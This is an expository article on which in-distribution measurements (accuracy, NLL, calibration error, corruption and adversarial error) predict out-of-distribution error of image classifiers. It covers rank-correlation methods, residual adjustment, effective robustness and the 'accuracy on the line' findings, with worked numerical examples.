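# Which in-distribution metrics predict out-of-distribution error

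## What is being predicted, and from which measurements?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "guitar" for a photograph, or "tumour" or "healthy" for a tissue slide. Developers train it on labelled examples, then test it on other labelled examples from the same source. In use, it often meets data from elsewhere, such as another hospital or a new camera, and usually makes more mistakes. Accuracy falls far more for some models than for others. People often have to choose a model without labelled data from where it will be used, so researchers have looked for measurements on the familiar data that predict which models will do best on the unfamiliar data. Test accuracy is the obvious candidate. Others include how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and its error on images that are blurred, noisy or deliberately altered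 to fool it. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers and may not carry over to text or other kinds of data.

PACS is a public collection of images that shows the same classes of object as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Suppose a team has nine neural networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team fine-tunes each network by continuing its training on the smaller set of PACS photographs. It wants to use one of the nine to classify sketches, but it has no labelled sketches. It can measure anything it likes on photographs held out of training, and it needs to know which measurement to use to choose the network.

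A model with lower in-distribution error can have higher out-of-distribution error. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned nine architectures on each of the four image styles in PACS and tested them on the other three, as part of a comparison over 172 pairs of datasets. Averaged over the four training styles, a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) misclassified 5.4% of test images in the style it was trained on and 49.9% in the others. ViT-B, a vision transformer, misclassified 6.3% and 41.5%. The ResNet-50 therefore had the lower test error in the training style, but its error on the new styles was more than eight points higher. However, DeiT, another transformer, had the lowest error of all nine architectures on both the training style (3.3%) and the new styles (33.3%).

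### The two kinds of data

In-distribution (ID) data are labelled test data from the same source as the model's training or fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data have the same classes but come from a different source. For the team above, the held-back photographs are ID and the sketches are OOD. If the team had fine-tuned on sketches instead, the sketches would be ID and the photographs OOD. A dataset pair is one ID dataset and one OOD dataset on which the same models are compared.

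The ID and OOD test sets must have the same classes. A model with no class for giraffes gets every giraffe wrong however well it handles sketches, so its error would not measure the effect of the change in style. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) therefore matched the classes. ObjectNet, one of their OOD test sets, shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so they computed ID accuracy only on ImageNet images from those classes. They also preferred test sets whose labels people had checked, because wrong labels lower accuracy for every model and can be mistaken for a failure to generalise.

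Taori and colleagues also distinguished natural shifts, where both datasets contain only unmodified images and differ because of how they were collected, from synthetic shifts, where the second dataset consists of altered versions of existing test images. Hand-drawn sketches are a natural shift from photographs, while test photographs run through an edge filter would be a synthetic one, though the two might look alike. Synthetic shifts are convenient because researchers can define them exactly and apply them to any image. Natural shifts mix changes in lighting, composition and type of object in proportions that nobody chose. Some datasets don't fit neatly into either category. ImageNet-A, for example, contains unaltered pictures from the web, but only ones that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

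### Five measurements

A proxy metric is a quantity that we can measure without the target OOD data and use to predict the model's error on that data. Five such metrics recur in the literature. Let the ID test set contain $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. For each image, the model outputs a probability $p(k \mid x_i)$ for every class $k$. Its prediction $\hat y_i$ is the most probable class, and its confidence $\hat p_i$ is the probability of that class.

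**Classification error** is the share of test images that the model labels wrongly, or one minus accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Err} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \neq y_i].$$

**Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** looks at the probability that the model gave to the correct class:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the correct class gives an NLL of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. NLL has no upper bound, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) restate the standard result that, in expectation, only the true class probabilities minimise NLL. They also found that late in the training of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, test error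 fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the same test images got worse.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** compares confidence with accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions that it makes with confidence 0.8, exactly 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level. A finite test set has too few predictions at any exact level, so the usual practice is to sort them by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

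$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Take 100 predictions in two bins. The first bin holds 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95, of which 54 are correct, an accuracy of 0.90. The second holds 40 with a mean confidence of 0.70, of which 24 are correct, an accuracy of 0.60. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07.$$

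The ECE depends on how predictions are binned. If 32 of the 40 less confident predictions had been correct, that bin would have been underconfident by 0.10 instead of overconfident, and the ECE would still be 0.07. But if all 100 predictions were then put in a single bin, the two gaps would nearly cancel. Mean confidence would be 0.85 and accuracy 0.86, so the ECE would be 0.01. A low ECE also doesn't imply a low error. On ten equally common classes, a model that guesses at random and always reports a confidence of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but wrong 90% of the time.

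**Corruption error** is classification error on altered copies of the ID test images. The standard alterations come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. If $E_{c,s}$ is the error under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the plain average is

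$$\mathrm{CorrErr} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}.$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide the summed errors for each corruption type by those of AlexNet, an early deep network, before averaging over types, because fog hides more of an object than a change of brightness does. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the average with and without this division. The two averages can rank models with similar errors differently, because the division gives more weight to the types on which AlexNet made few mistakes.

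**Adversarial error** replaces the fixed list of alterations with a search for the most damaging small one. With $\delta$ for a change to the pixel values and $\varepsilon$ for the largest size allowed,

$$\mathrm{AdvErr} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[\hat y(x_i + \delta) \neq y_i].$$

For large networks, evaluators approximate this maximum with an attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard method. It computes how the model's loss responds to each pixel, moves the image a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the allowed range if necessary, and repeats. The search can miss harmful changes, so the measured value is a lower bound on the true maximum, and the gap can be wide. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial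 Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested more than 50 published models, most of them with defences against attack, and found that accuracy under attack was over 10% lower than reported for 13 of them. Part of the drop came from using APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that halves its step size whenever progress stalls.

All five metrics need labelled ID test data. Beyond that their demands differ widely, as the following table shows for a single test image.

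| Metric | What it needs from the model or the images | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | the predicted class | one forward pass |
| NLL | the probability of the correct class | the same pass |
| ECE | the predicted class and its confidence | the same pass |
| Corruption error | altered copies of the image | 75 forward passes for the 15 types at five severities |
| Adversarial error | gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels | one forward and one backward pass per step, often for 100 steps |

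Computing gradients requires access to the network's weights, which customers of a commercial image service do not have. Some attacks only send queries, but the one in Croce and Hein's test suite may use 5,000 queries on an image.

Corruption error and adversarial error also partly reflect error on clean images. An image that the model misclassifies when unaltered also counts as wrong under attack, and it will usually stay wrong under fog. To adjust for this, some studies, such as *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), report accuracy on corrupted or attacked images as a fraction of accuracy on clean ones.

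### Why anyone expected them to work

ID error should carry some information about OOD error, since a model that recognises dogs poorly in photographs has no obvious reason to do better on sketches. Each of the other metrics has its own rationale.

Corruptions are meant to sample the shifts that a model may encounter. Hendrycks and Dietterich tie the corruption types to physical causes (noise from low light, motion blur from a moving camera, frost on a lens) and define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions drawn at roughly their real-world frequency. They argue that a gain across so many varied distortions should indicate a general gain in robustness. This argument depends on how well the corruptions represent other shifts, and none of the 15 types turns a photograph into a line drawing or changes the staining of a tissue slide. Whether models that withstand blur also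 withstand a new source of images therefore has to be tested.

The case for attacks rests on the worst small change to an image rather than the average one. If no small change to an image can make the model fail, then no dataset that differs from the training data by small changes can make it fail either, whatever the cause of those changes. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, measuring the gap between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the pixel values of images from the first must shift to produce the second. Suppose the largest change in the model's loss from altering a training image by at most $2r$, averaged over the training images, is no more than $\epsilon$. Then, with high probability, the worst expected loss on any distribution within distance $r$ of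 the training distribution differs from the average training loss by at most $\epsilon$ plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

The bound covers only distributions within distance $r$ of the training distribution. Yi and colleagues point out that it becomes vacuous for distributions far from the training data, and give the example of photographs and cartoons, where most pixels differ. The team with its sketches is in the same position. For their image experiments, Yi and colleagues used corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as the OOD data, and the theorem fits synthetic shifts like these best.

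Calibration instead appealed to researchers because it seemed to show whether a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian-detection network is unsure. A model whose confidence falls when it has little evidence might also have learned to use the right evidence, but a low ECE does not guarantee this, since the random guesser is calibrated too. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) offers a firmer link, but for calibration on several domains at once. If a confidence of 0.8 means 80% correct in every hospital from which one has data, the model's output has the same relation to the label in all of them, which is a simple form of invariance. Calibration on a single ID dataset is a much weaker condition. NLL penalises both mistakes and misplaced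 confidence, so the reasons for hoping that accuracy or calibration would predict OOD error also apply to it.

These ideas developed largely separately. Wenzel and colleagues describe a field split into sub-communities that shared an aim but used separate tests and gave conflicting advice. Three years later, Hesse and colleagues still found parallel lines of research, each on one quality of a network. The founding papers also used different kinds of test data. Mądry and colleagues tested their defences on attacked versions of two sets of small images, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues assumed that training, validation and test data all came from one distribution, and Hendrycks and Dietterich altered ImageNet. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) did connect two of these lines, finding that models tend to be more overconfident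 on the images that are easiest to attack. But that result relates two proxies to each other and does not show whether either one predicts error on natural OOD data. Finding that out requires measuring all the proxies on the same models and then testing those models on a natural shift.

### Two neighbouring problems

Much "out-of-distribution" work concerns detecting OOD inputs, which is a different task. A detector should flag foreign inputs, typically those that belong to none of the known classes. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) therefore treats detection as a yes-or-no classification, which suits measures such as precision and recall. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) includes both tasks. On ImageNet-A, the model is scored on how accurately it names the objects in difficult photographs. On ImageNet-O, it must give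 foreign images a higher anomaly score than ordinary ImageNet images. A network may do well at one task and badly at the other. Success at detection also depends on the method that turns the network's outputs into an alarm, which is why Hesse and colleagues left detection out of their comparison.

The other neighbouring problem is estimating accuracy from unlabelled target data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, for instance, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) learn a confidence threshold on labelled ID data and use the share of unlabelled target images above it as the estimate. Such a method estimates accuracy for one model on one target, and it needs images from that target. A team with a few hundred unlabelled sketches could try it. The five metrics above need no sketches, but they are used only to rank the nine networks.

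## How can one tell whether a metric adds anything to accuracy?

To test a proxy metric, researchers use dataset pairs whose OOD data has labels. For many models, they measure the metric on ID data and the error on OOD data, then check how closely the two rankings of the models agree. If the rankings agree on many dataset pairs, a team without labelled OOD data has some reason to rely on the metric. But the rankings may agree only because the metric and OOD error both follow ID error, which the team can measure anyway. Researchers therefore calculate how well the metric predicts OOD error by itself and how well it predicts the part of OOD error that ID error doesn't explain.

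### Rank correlation

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. Rank the $n$ models from 1 (lowest) to $n$ (highest) by the metric, and again by OOD error. If $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $j$ and no models tie, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The raw predictiveness of a metric is its rank correlation $\rho$ with OOD error. This is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the models' ranks on the metric and their ranks on OOD error, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values scattered around 0. Lower values are meant to be better for all five metrics defined above, so a positive $\rho$ means that models that look better on ID data also tend to make fewer OOD mistakes.

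Ranks suit the team with nine networks, because it only needs to know which network is best. They also limit the influence of extreme values. In Wenzel and colleagues' data, most NLL values lay between 0 and 5, but some reached ten billion. One such value would dominate an ordinary correlation, whereas in a ranking it comes last. Wenzel and colleagues also tried ordinary correlations and found the same order of predictiveness among the metrics. But ranks ignore the size of differences. Swapping two neighbouring models lowers $\rho$ by the same amount whether their errors differ by a tenth of a point or by ten points.

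### Why the correlation is computed within each pair

With many dataset pairs, it is tempting to put all the models into one large scatter plot and compute a single correlation. That can produce a trend that exists in none of the pairs. Suppose researchers test four models on an easy pair and four on a hard one, with these invented error rates:

| Dataset pair | ID error (%) | OOD error (%) |
|---|---|---|
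| Easy | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 11, 13, 10, 12 |
| Hard | 32, 33, 34, 35 | 61, 63, 60, 62 |

Within each pair, the rank correlation between ID and OOD error is 0. Over all eight models it is 0.76, because every model on the hard pair has higher ID and OOD error than every model on the other pair. Even if the correlation within each pair were −1, the pooled correlation would be 0.52. A team chooses between models for one particular shift, so only the correlation within a pair is relevant.

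Wenzel and colleagues therefore computed $\rho$ separately for each of their 172 pairs and then averaged. The pairs come from ten tasks, each a group of datasets with the same classes, such as the four PACS styles. The tasks differ greatly in size. SVIRO, a set of simulated images of car interiors, has ten datasets, one per vehicle, and each can serve as ID data for the other nine, which makes 90 pairs. Four other tasks have one pair each. To keep SVIRO from supplying more than half of the result, the study gives every task the same weight. With $K$ tasks, and $T_t$ the set of pairs in task $t$, the average is

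$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|T_t|}\sum_{i\in T_t}\rho_i.$$

However, this gives the single pair from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, as much weight as all 90 SVIRO pairs together, so a chance result on that pair can noticeably change the average.

Wenzel and colleagues point out that such an average is not itself a correlation. An average of 0.5 could mean 0.5 on every pair, 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest, or 1 on three quarters and −1 on the remaining quarter. In the last case, choosing a model by the metric would select the worst one on a quarter of the pairs. The sign did change between tasks in their data, where good calibration went with low OOD error on wildlife-camera photographs but high OOD error on satellite images. Readers therefore need the spread over pairs or tasks as well as the average.

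### Removing what ID error already explains

Raw predictiveness can't show whether a metric is worth measuring in addition to accuracy. For that, Wenzel and colleagues use an adjusted score, which they compute for each dataset pair in three steps:

1. Fit a straight line by least squares that predicts OOD error from ID error across the models.
2. Subtract each model's predicted OOD error from its actual OOD error. The difference is the model's residual. A positive residual means more OOD mistakes than its ID error would suggest.
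3. Compute the rank correlation between the metric and the residuals.

Averaging over pairs as before gives the adjusted predictiveness of the metric.

Consider five invented models, A to E, and two metrics, P and Q. All errors are percentages.

| Model | ID error | OOD error | Metric P | Metric Q | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 2.4 |
| B | 8 | 28 | 22 | 2 | −4.0 |
| C | 10 | 36 | 30 | 7 | 1.1 |
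| D | 14 | 41 | 33 | 4 | 0.2 |
| E | 20 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.3 |

The fitted line is

$$\text{predicted OOD error} = 20.2 + 1.47 \times \text{ID error}.$$

For model A it predicts 27.6, and the actual error is 30, which leaves a residual of 2.4. The ranks of A to E are 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 by OOD error and 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 by residual. Metric P ranks the models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and metric Q ranks them 5, 1, 4, 2, 3. Putting these into Spearman's formula gives:

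| Metric | $\sum d^2$ against OOD error | Raw score | $\sum d^2$ against residuals | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.9 | 26 | −0.3 |
| Q | 18 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

P puts the models in exactly the same order as ID error, so its ranking adds nothing for a team that already knows ID error, even though P looks like an excellent predictor. Q orders the residuals perfectly, although it looks useless by itself. It also helps correct the one mistake in the ID error ranking, which places A ahead of B even though B does better on the OOD data. Q is lowest for B. However, Q is only useful in combination with ID error. Used alone, it would put D second, although D's OOD error is 13 points higher than B's.

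ID error itself has a rank correlation of −0.3 with these residuals, so P's adjusted score of −0.3 doesn't mean that low values of P are a bad sign. Least squares makes the ordinary correlation between ID error and the residuals zero, but not necessarily the rank correlation. With few models, a metric that only copies ID error can therefore have an adjusted score noticeably above or below zero.

Five models are not enough to draw conclusions about Q either. They can be ordered in 120 ways, so a metric unrelated to the residuals has a 1 in 120 chance of matching their order perfectly. Q's adjusted score is also sensitive to sampling noise. If D's OOD error were 42% instead of 41%, the line would shift and the score would fall from 1.0 to 0.7. A different random sample of OOD images could easily produce that change, because the standard error of a 41% error rate measured on 2,000 images is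 about 1.1 points.

### Partial correlation and effective robustness

Partial rank correlation is another way to take ID error into account. Write $M$ for the metric, $Y$ for OOD error and $X$ for ID error. The partial correlation combines the three rank correlations between them:

$$\rho_{MY\cdot X} = \frac{\rho_{MY} - \rho_{MX}\,\rho_{XY}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{MX}^2)(1-\rho_{XY}^2)}}.$$

For metric Q, $\rho_{MY}=0.1$, $\rho_{MX}=-0.3$ and $\rho_{XY}=0.9$, so the partial correlation is 0.89. For metric P, $\rho_{MX}$ is 1, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. This is reasonable because P never varies among models with the same rank on ID error.

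The residual method removes the influence of ID error from OOD error only, whereas partial correlation removes it from the metric too. For ordinary correlations, the residual score equals the partial correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r_{MX}^2}$, where $r_{MX}$ is the correlation between the metric and ID error. This holds only roughly for rank correlations. If a metric has a correlation of 0.9 with ID error, its residual score cannot exceed 0.44, even if everything else in the metric predicts OOD error perfectly. A low residual score for a metric that closely follows accuracy is therefore partly a product of the method. Partial correlation avoids this ceiling, but it becomes unstable when the metric and ID error are almost interchangeable, because its denominator is then close to zero.

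Mahbub and Biswas (2026) report a raw, a partial and a residual score for the same metric in *STAMP*. The metric compares how much a model's output changes between two X-rays of one patient with how much it changes between X-rays of different patients. They trained or collected 44 chest X-ray models and tested them on radiographs from Vietnam. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random image with a disease above a random image without it, instead of classification error. The raw correlation between the metric and OOD performance was 0.855. Controlling for ID performance reduced it to a partial correlation of 0.545, and the metric's correlation with residuals from a trend line was 0.411. From the reported figures, the formula implies a rank correlation of about 0.80 between the metric and ID performance, so one would expect the residual score to be the lowest.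 The preprint gives another of its partial correlations as 0.949 in a table and 0.935 in the text, so the exact decimals may be unreliable.

Effective robustness also starts from a trend line, but it describes a model instead of a metric. Taori and colleagues introduced it to separate robustness from plain accuracy. If $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that one would expect from a model with ID accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of model $f$ is

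$$\mathrm{ER}(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)).$$

Effective robustness is the model's height above the ID–OOD trend line, in points of accuracy. Model B above has a residual of −4.0 in error, so its effective robustness relative to that line is +4.0. Taori and colleagues instead fit their line only to 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special measure to make them robust, so that the models under study don't influence the fit. They also fit it after a logit transformation, $\mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

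A modified model can lie above the line and still be less accurate on OOD data than the original. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy of the modified model minus that of the original. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But those built on ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the training had lowered their accuracy on the shifted data on average.

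A model's height above the line also depends on which data count as ID. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compare 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of photographs with captions. The OOD data were ImageNet-V2, a test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. With ImageNet as the ID test set, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line and so seemed more robust. With a YFCC test set, the ImageNet models seemed more robust. Each group seemed more robust when the ID test set did not match its training data, because its ID accuracy was then low and the line predicted low OOD accuracy.

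To fix this, Shi and colleagues fit a plane that predicts OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, again on the logit scale. They tried it on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture, with CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10, as the OOD data. The average effective robustness of the ImageNet models fell from 3.9 points with one ID accuracy to 0.6 with two. The same problem affects adjusted predictiveness. If the models had different training data, a metric may predict the residuals only because it is correlated with which data a model was trained on.

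### The choice of target

Some studies replace OOD error as the target with the gap (ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy) or the share of ID accuracy that a model keeps (OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy). These targets can rank the same two models differently. The accuracies of models F and G below come from an example by Taori and colleagues, who don't use these letters. Models H and J are invented.

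| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap | OOD divided by ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 80% | **75%** | 5 points | 0.94 |
| G | 90% | **76%** | 14 points | 0.84 |
| H | 60% | **50%** | 10 points | 0.83 |
| J | 90% | **78%** | 12 points | 0.87 |

Model G makes fewer OOD mistakes than F, but F has the smaller gap and the higher ratio. H has a smaller gap than J, but J has the higher OOD accuracy and the higher ratio. A metric that always ranked the model with the lower OOD error first would therefore get the gap wrong on both pairs.

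The gap can also be misleading across many models. It equals OOD error minus ID error, so it is like a residual from a line with a slope fixed at 1. If the real slope is 1.47, as for models A to E, the gap tends to grow with ID error, and any metric that rises with ID error will predict it. If the real slope is below 1, more accurate models tend to have larger gaps, and the same metric will seem to predict the gap in the wrong direction.

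Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, use gaps as their targets and warn that a model with low accuracy on both kinds of data may have the smallest gap. The random guesser from the discussion of ECE, for example, has 10% accuracy everywhere and no gap. The targets can also disagree among good models. Averaged over the tasks of Wenzel and colleagues, DeiT had the lowest OOD error (36.4%) but ViT-B had the smallest gap (25.9 points against DeiT's 26.3), although the gaps are too close to separate the two reliably. OOD error is the right target for the team with nine networks, because a small drop in accuracy doesn't help users if the model was inaccurate to begin with. The gap and the residual are better for studying why some models lose more accuracy than others.

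### Common ways to get a misleading score

**A correlation depends on how widely the models' accuracy varies.** The rank correlation between ID and OOD error is 0.9 over all five models A to E, but 0.5 over A, B and C alone. If a study only includes models with nearly equal ID error, accuracy will look like a weak predictor, and another metric may look better just because it varies more. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports models with 95% ID accuracy on Camelyon17 whose OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance for its two classes, to 95%. ID accuracy cannot explain any of the differences within that group. If a study instead includes many runs that failed to train properly, almost any measure of quality will separate the failures from the rest and get a high raw score.

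Filtering runs on one metric can have the same effect. In their main analysis, Nakai and colleagues kept only runs whose cross-entropy loss (another name for NLL) was at most 0.01 on the source data. They had not fixed this threshold in advance, and they note that it restricts the range of cross-entropy, one of the metrics they were testing. They therefore also report results with other thresholds and with no threshold.

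A small ID test set makes the measured ID error noisy, so the regression removes too little of the real effect of accuracy. Another metric that reflects the same underlying quality can then get a positive adjusted score by acting as a second measurement of accuracy. A larger ID test set would provide the same benefit as adding that metric.

Excluding runs on reduced training sets, Wenzel and colleagues planned 216 fine-tuned networks for each dataset, but these start from only nine sets of pretrained weights, so the 24 versions of each network are not independent evidence about how architectures behave. Groups with different pre-training can also follow different trend lines. On iWildCam, a wildlife photo dataset, Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line and models trained from scratch followed another. If a single line were fitted to both groups, the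 residuals would mostly reflect which group a model belongs to, and any metric that differs between the groups would seem to add information beyond accuracy.

One check is to repeat the calculation within each group of models. Mahbub and Biswas did this for the correlation between their metric and an estimate of how sensitive a model's output is to its input. The rank correlation was 0.545 across all models, but only 0.236 among convolutional networks and 0.182 among transformers and similar designs. Neither of the smaller values was statistically significant, though a moderate real correlation could go undetected in groups this small. A stricter check compares only models that differ in a single training setting, as the granulated Kendall score does.

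If the trend is curved, a straight line leaves residuals that still depend on ID error, so a metric that tracks ID error can correlate with them. Miller and colleagues found much straighter trends after a probit transformation, which resembles the logit. On the logit scale, going from 98% to 99% accuracy is about 18 times as large a change as going from 50% to 51%. Wenzel and colleagues fit the line to untransformed errors. For models A to E, fitting it to logit accuracies instead would change Q's adjusted score from 1.0 to 0.9 and P's from −0.3 to −0.1.

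Taori and colleagues found a trend on ImageNet-A that no smooth transformation would straighten. The dataset's creators used a ResNet-50 to select the images. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, scores rise steeply. Taori and colleagues fitted a separate line on each side of the bend.

When a study tries many metrics on few models, a useless metric can score well by chance. If a metric has no relation to the target, its $\rho$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of models. That is 0.5 for five models, 0.35 for nine and 0.15 for 44. The best of twenty such metrics, if they are unrelated to each other, has an expected $\rho$ of around 0.6 with nine models and nearly 0.3 with 44. With five models, at least one of the twenty is more likely than not to reach 0.9. Testing the winning metric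 on new models and new dataset pairs guards against such chance results.

Comparisons between metrics also need to use the same models for each metric. Mahbub and Biswas compare their metric with 21 others, but they had data on all 44 models for only some of the metrics. On the Vietnamese radiographs, a variant of their metric that uses rotated images scored 0.860 over 31 models, and the main version scored 0.855 over 44. The different sets of models could easily account for a difference that small.

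## Is plain accuracy the best single predictor?

ID error has the best record of any single ID metric for predicting how models will rank on OOD data. In a 2022 comparison by Wenzel and colleagues, it beat every other ID metric, but its average rank correlation with OOD error was only about 0.49. By contrast, a 2021 study found that ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy almost perfectly on most dataset pairs.

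### The straight lines of 2021

By 2021, researchers had rebuilt the test sets of several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original collection procedure. Networks lost accuracy on the new images, but the new accuracies were almost a linear function of the old ones. To test how far this pattern extends, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to convolutional networks and transformers, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

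Both axes use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy $p$, written $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the point that has a share $p$ of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. A trend in raw accuracy often has to bend as it nears 100%, but a trend on the probit scale can stay straight because the scale has no upper limit.

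The table gives some of the fits. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in probit OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training and ID test data | OOD data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with the same classes but images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
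| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects whose pose the model estimates | the same objects with altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | photos from other wildlife cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | photos from other wildlife cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

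$R^2$ can be high even when models lose accuracy out of distribution. The lines mostly ran well below the diagonal on which ID and OOD accuracy are equal, but the relation between the two accuracies stayed stable. Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and training time, and trained on between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set. These changes moved models up or down the line but not off it.

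Two exceptions were Camelyon17, where OOD accuracies varied widely, and an earlier version of iWildCam, where the trend was much weaker. That version of iWildCam randomly split photos from the training cameras between the training and ID test sets. Wildlife cameras take pictures in bursts, so some ID test photos showed the same animal seconds after a training photo. Fine-tuned models all scored high on that test set, but their accuracies varied more on photos from new cameras. A test set with near-copies of training images can therefore make ID accuracy useless for ranking models, even when the OOD data stay the same.

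The line also depends on the models' training data. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without training them on it, the models followed a different line, closer to the diagonal. The researchers' formal conjecture therefore covers only particular shifts, such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, and models trained in the standard way on the ID data. Where it holds, a team can find the best model for the shifted data by picking the one with the highest ID accuracy.

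### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues also describe a simple mathematical setting that produces such a line. It has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, equal to $y\mu$ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The vector $\mu$ is the signal that separates the classes. The shift changes signal and noise to

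$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

Here $\alpha$ rescales the signal and $\gamma$ rescales the noise. $\Delta$ is a random unit vector, and $\beta$ sets how far the class means move along it.

A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Its ID accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right),$$

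so the probit of its accuracy is just the ratio of signal to noise in the direction that the classifier uses. Putting in the shifted values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it is small when $d$ is large, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The theorem makes this exact. If $\theta$ is independent of $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

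$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

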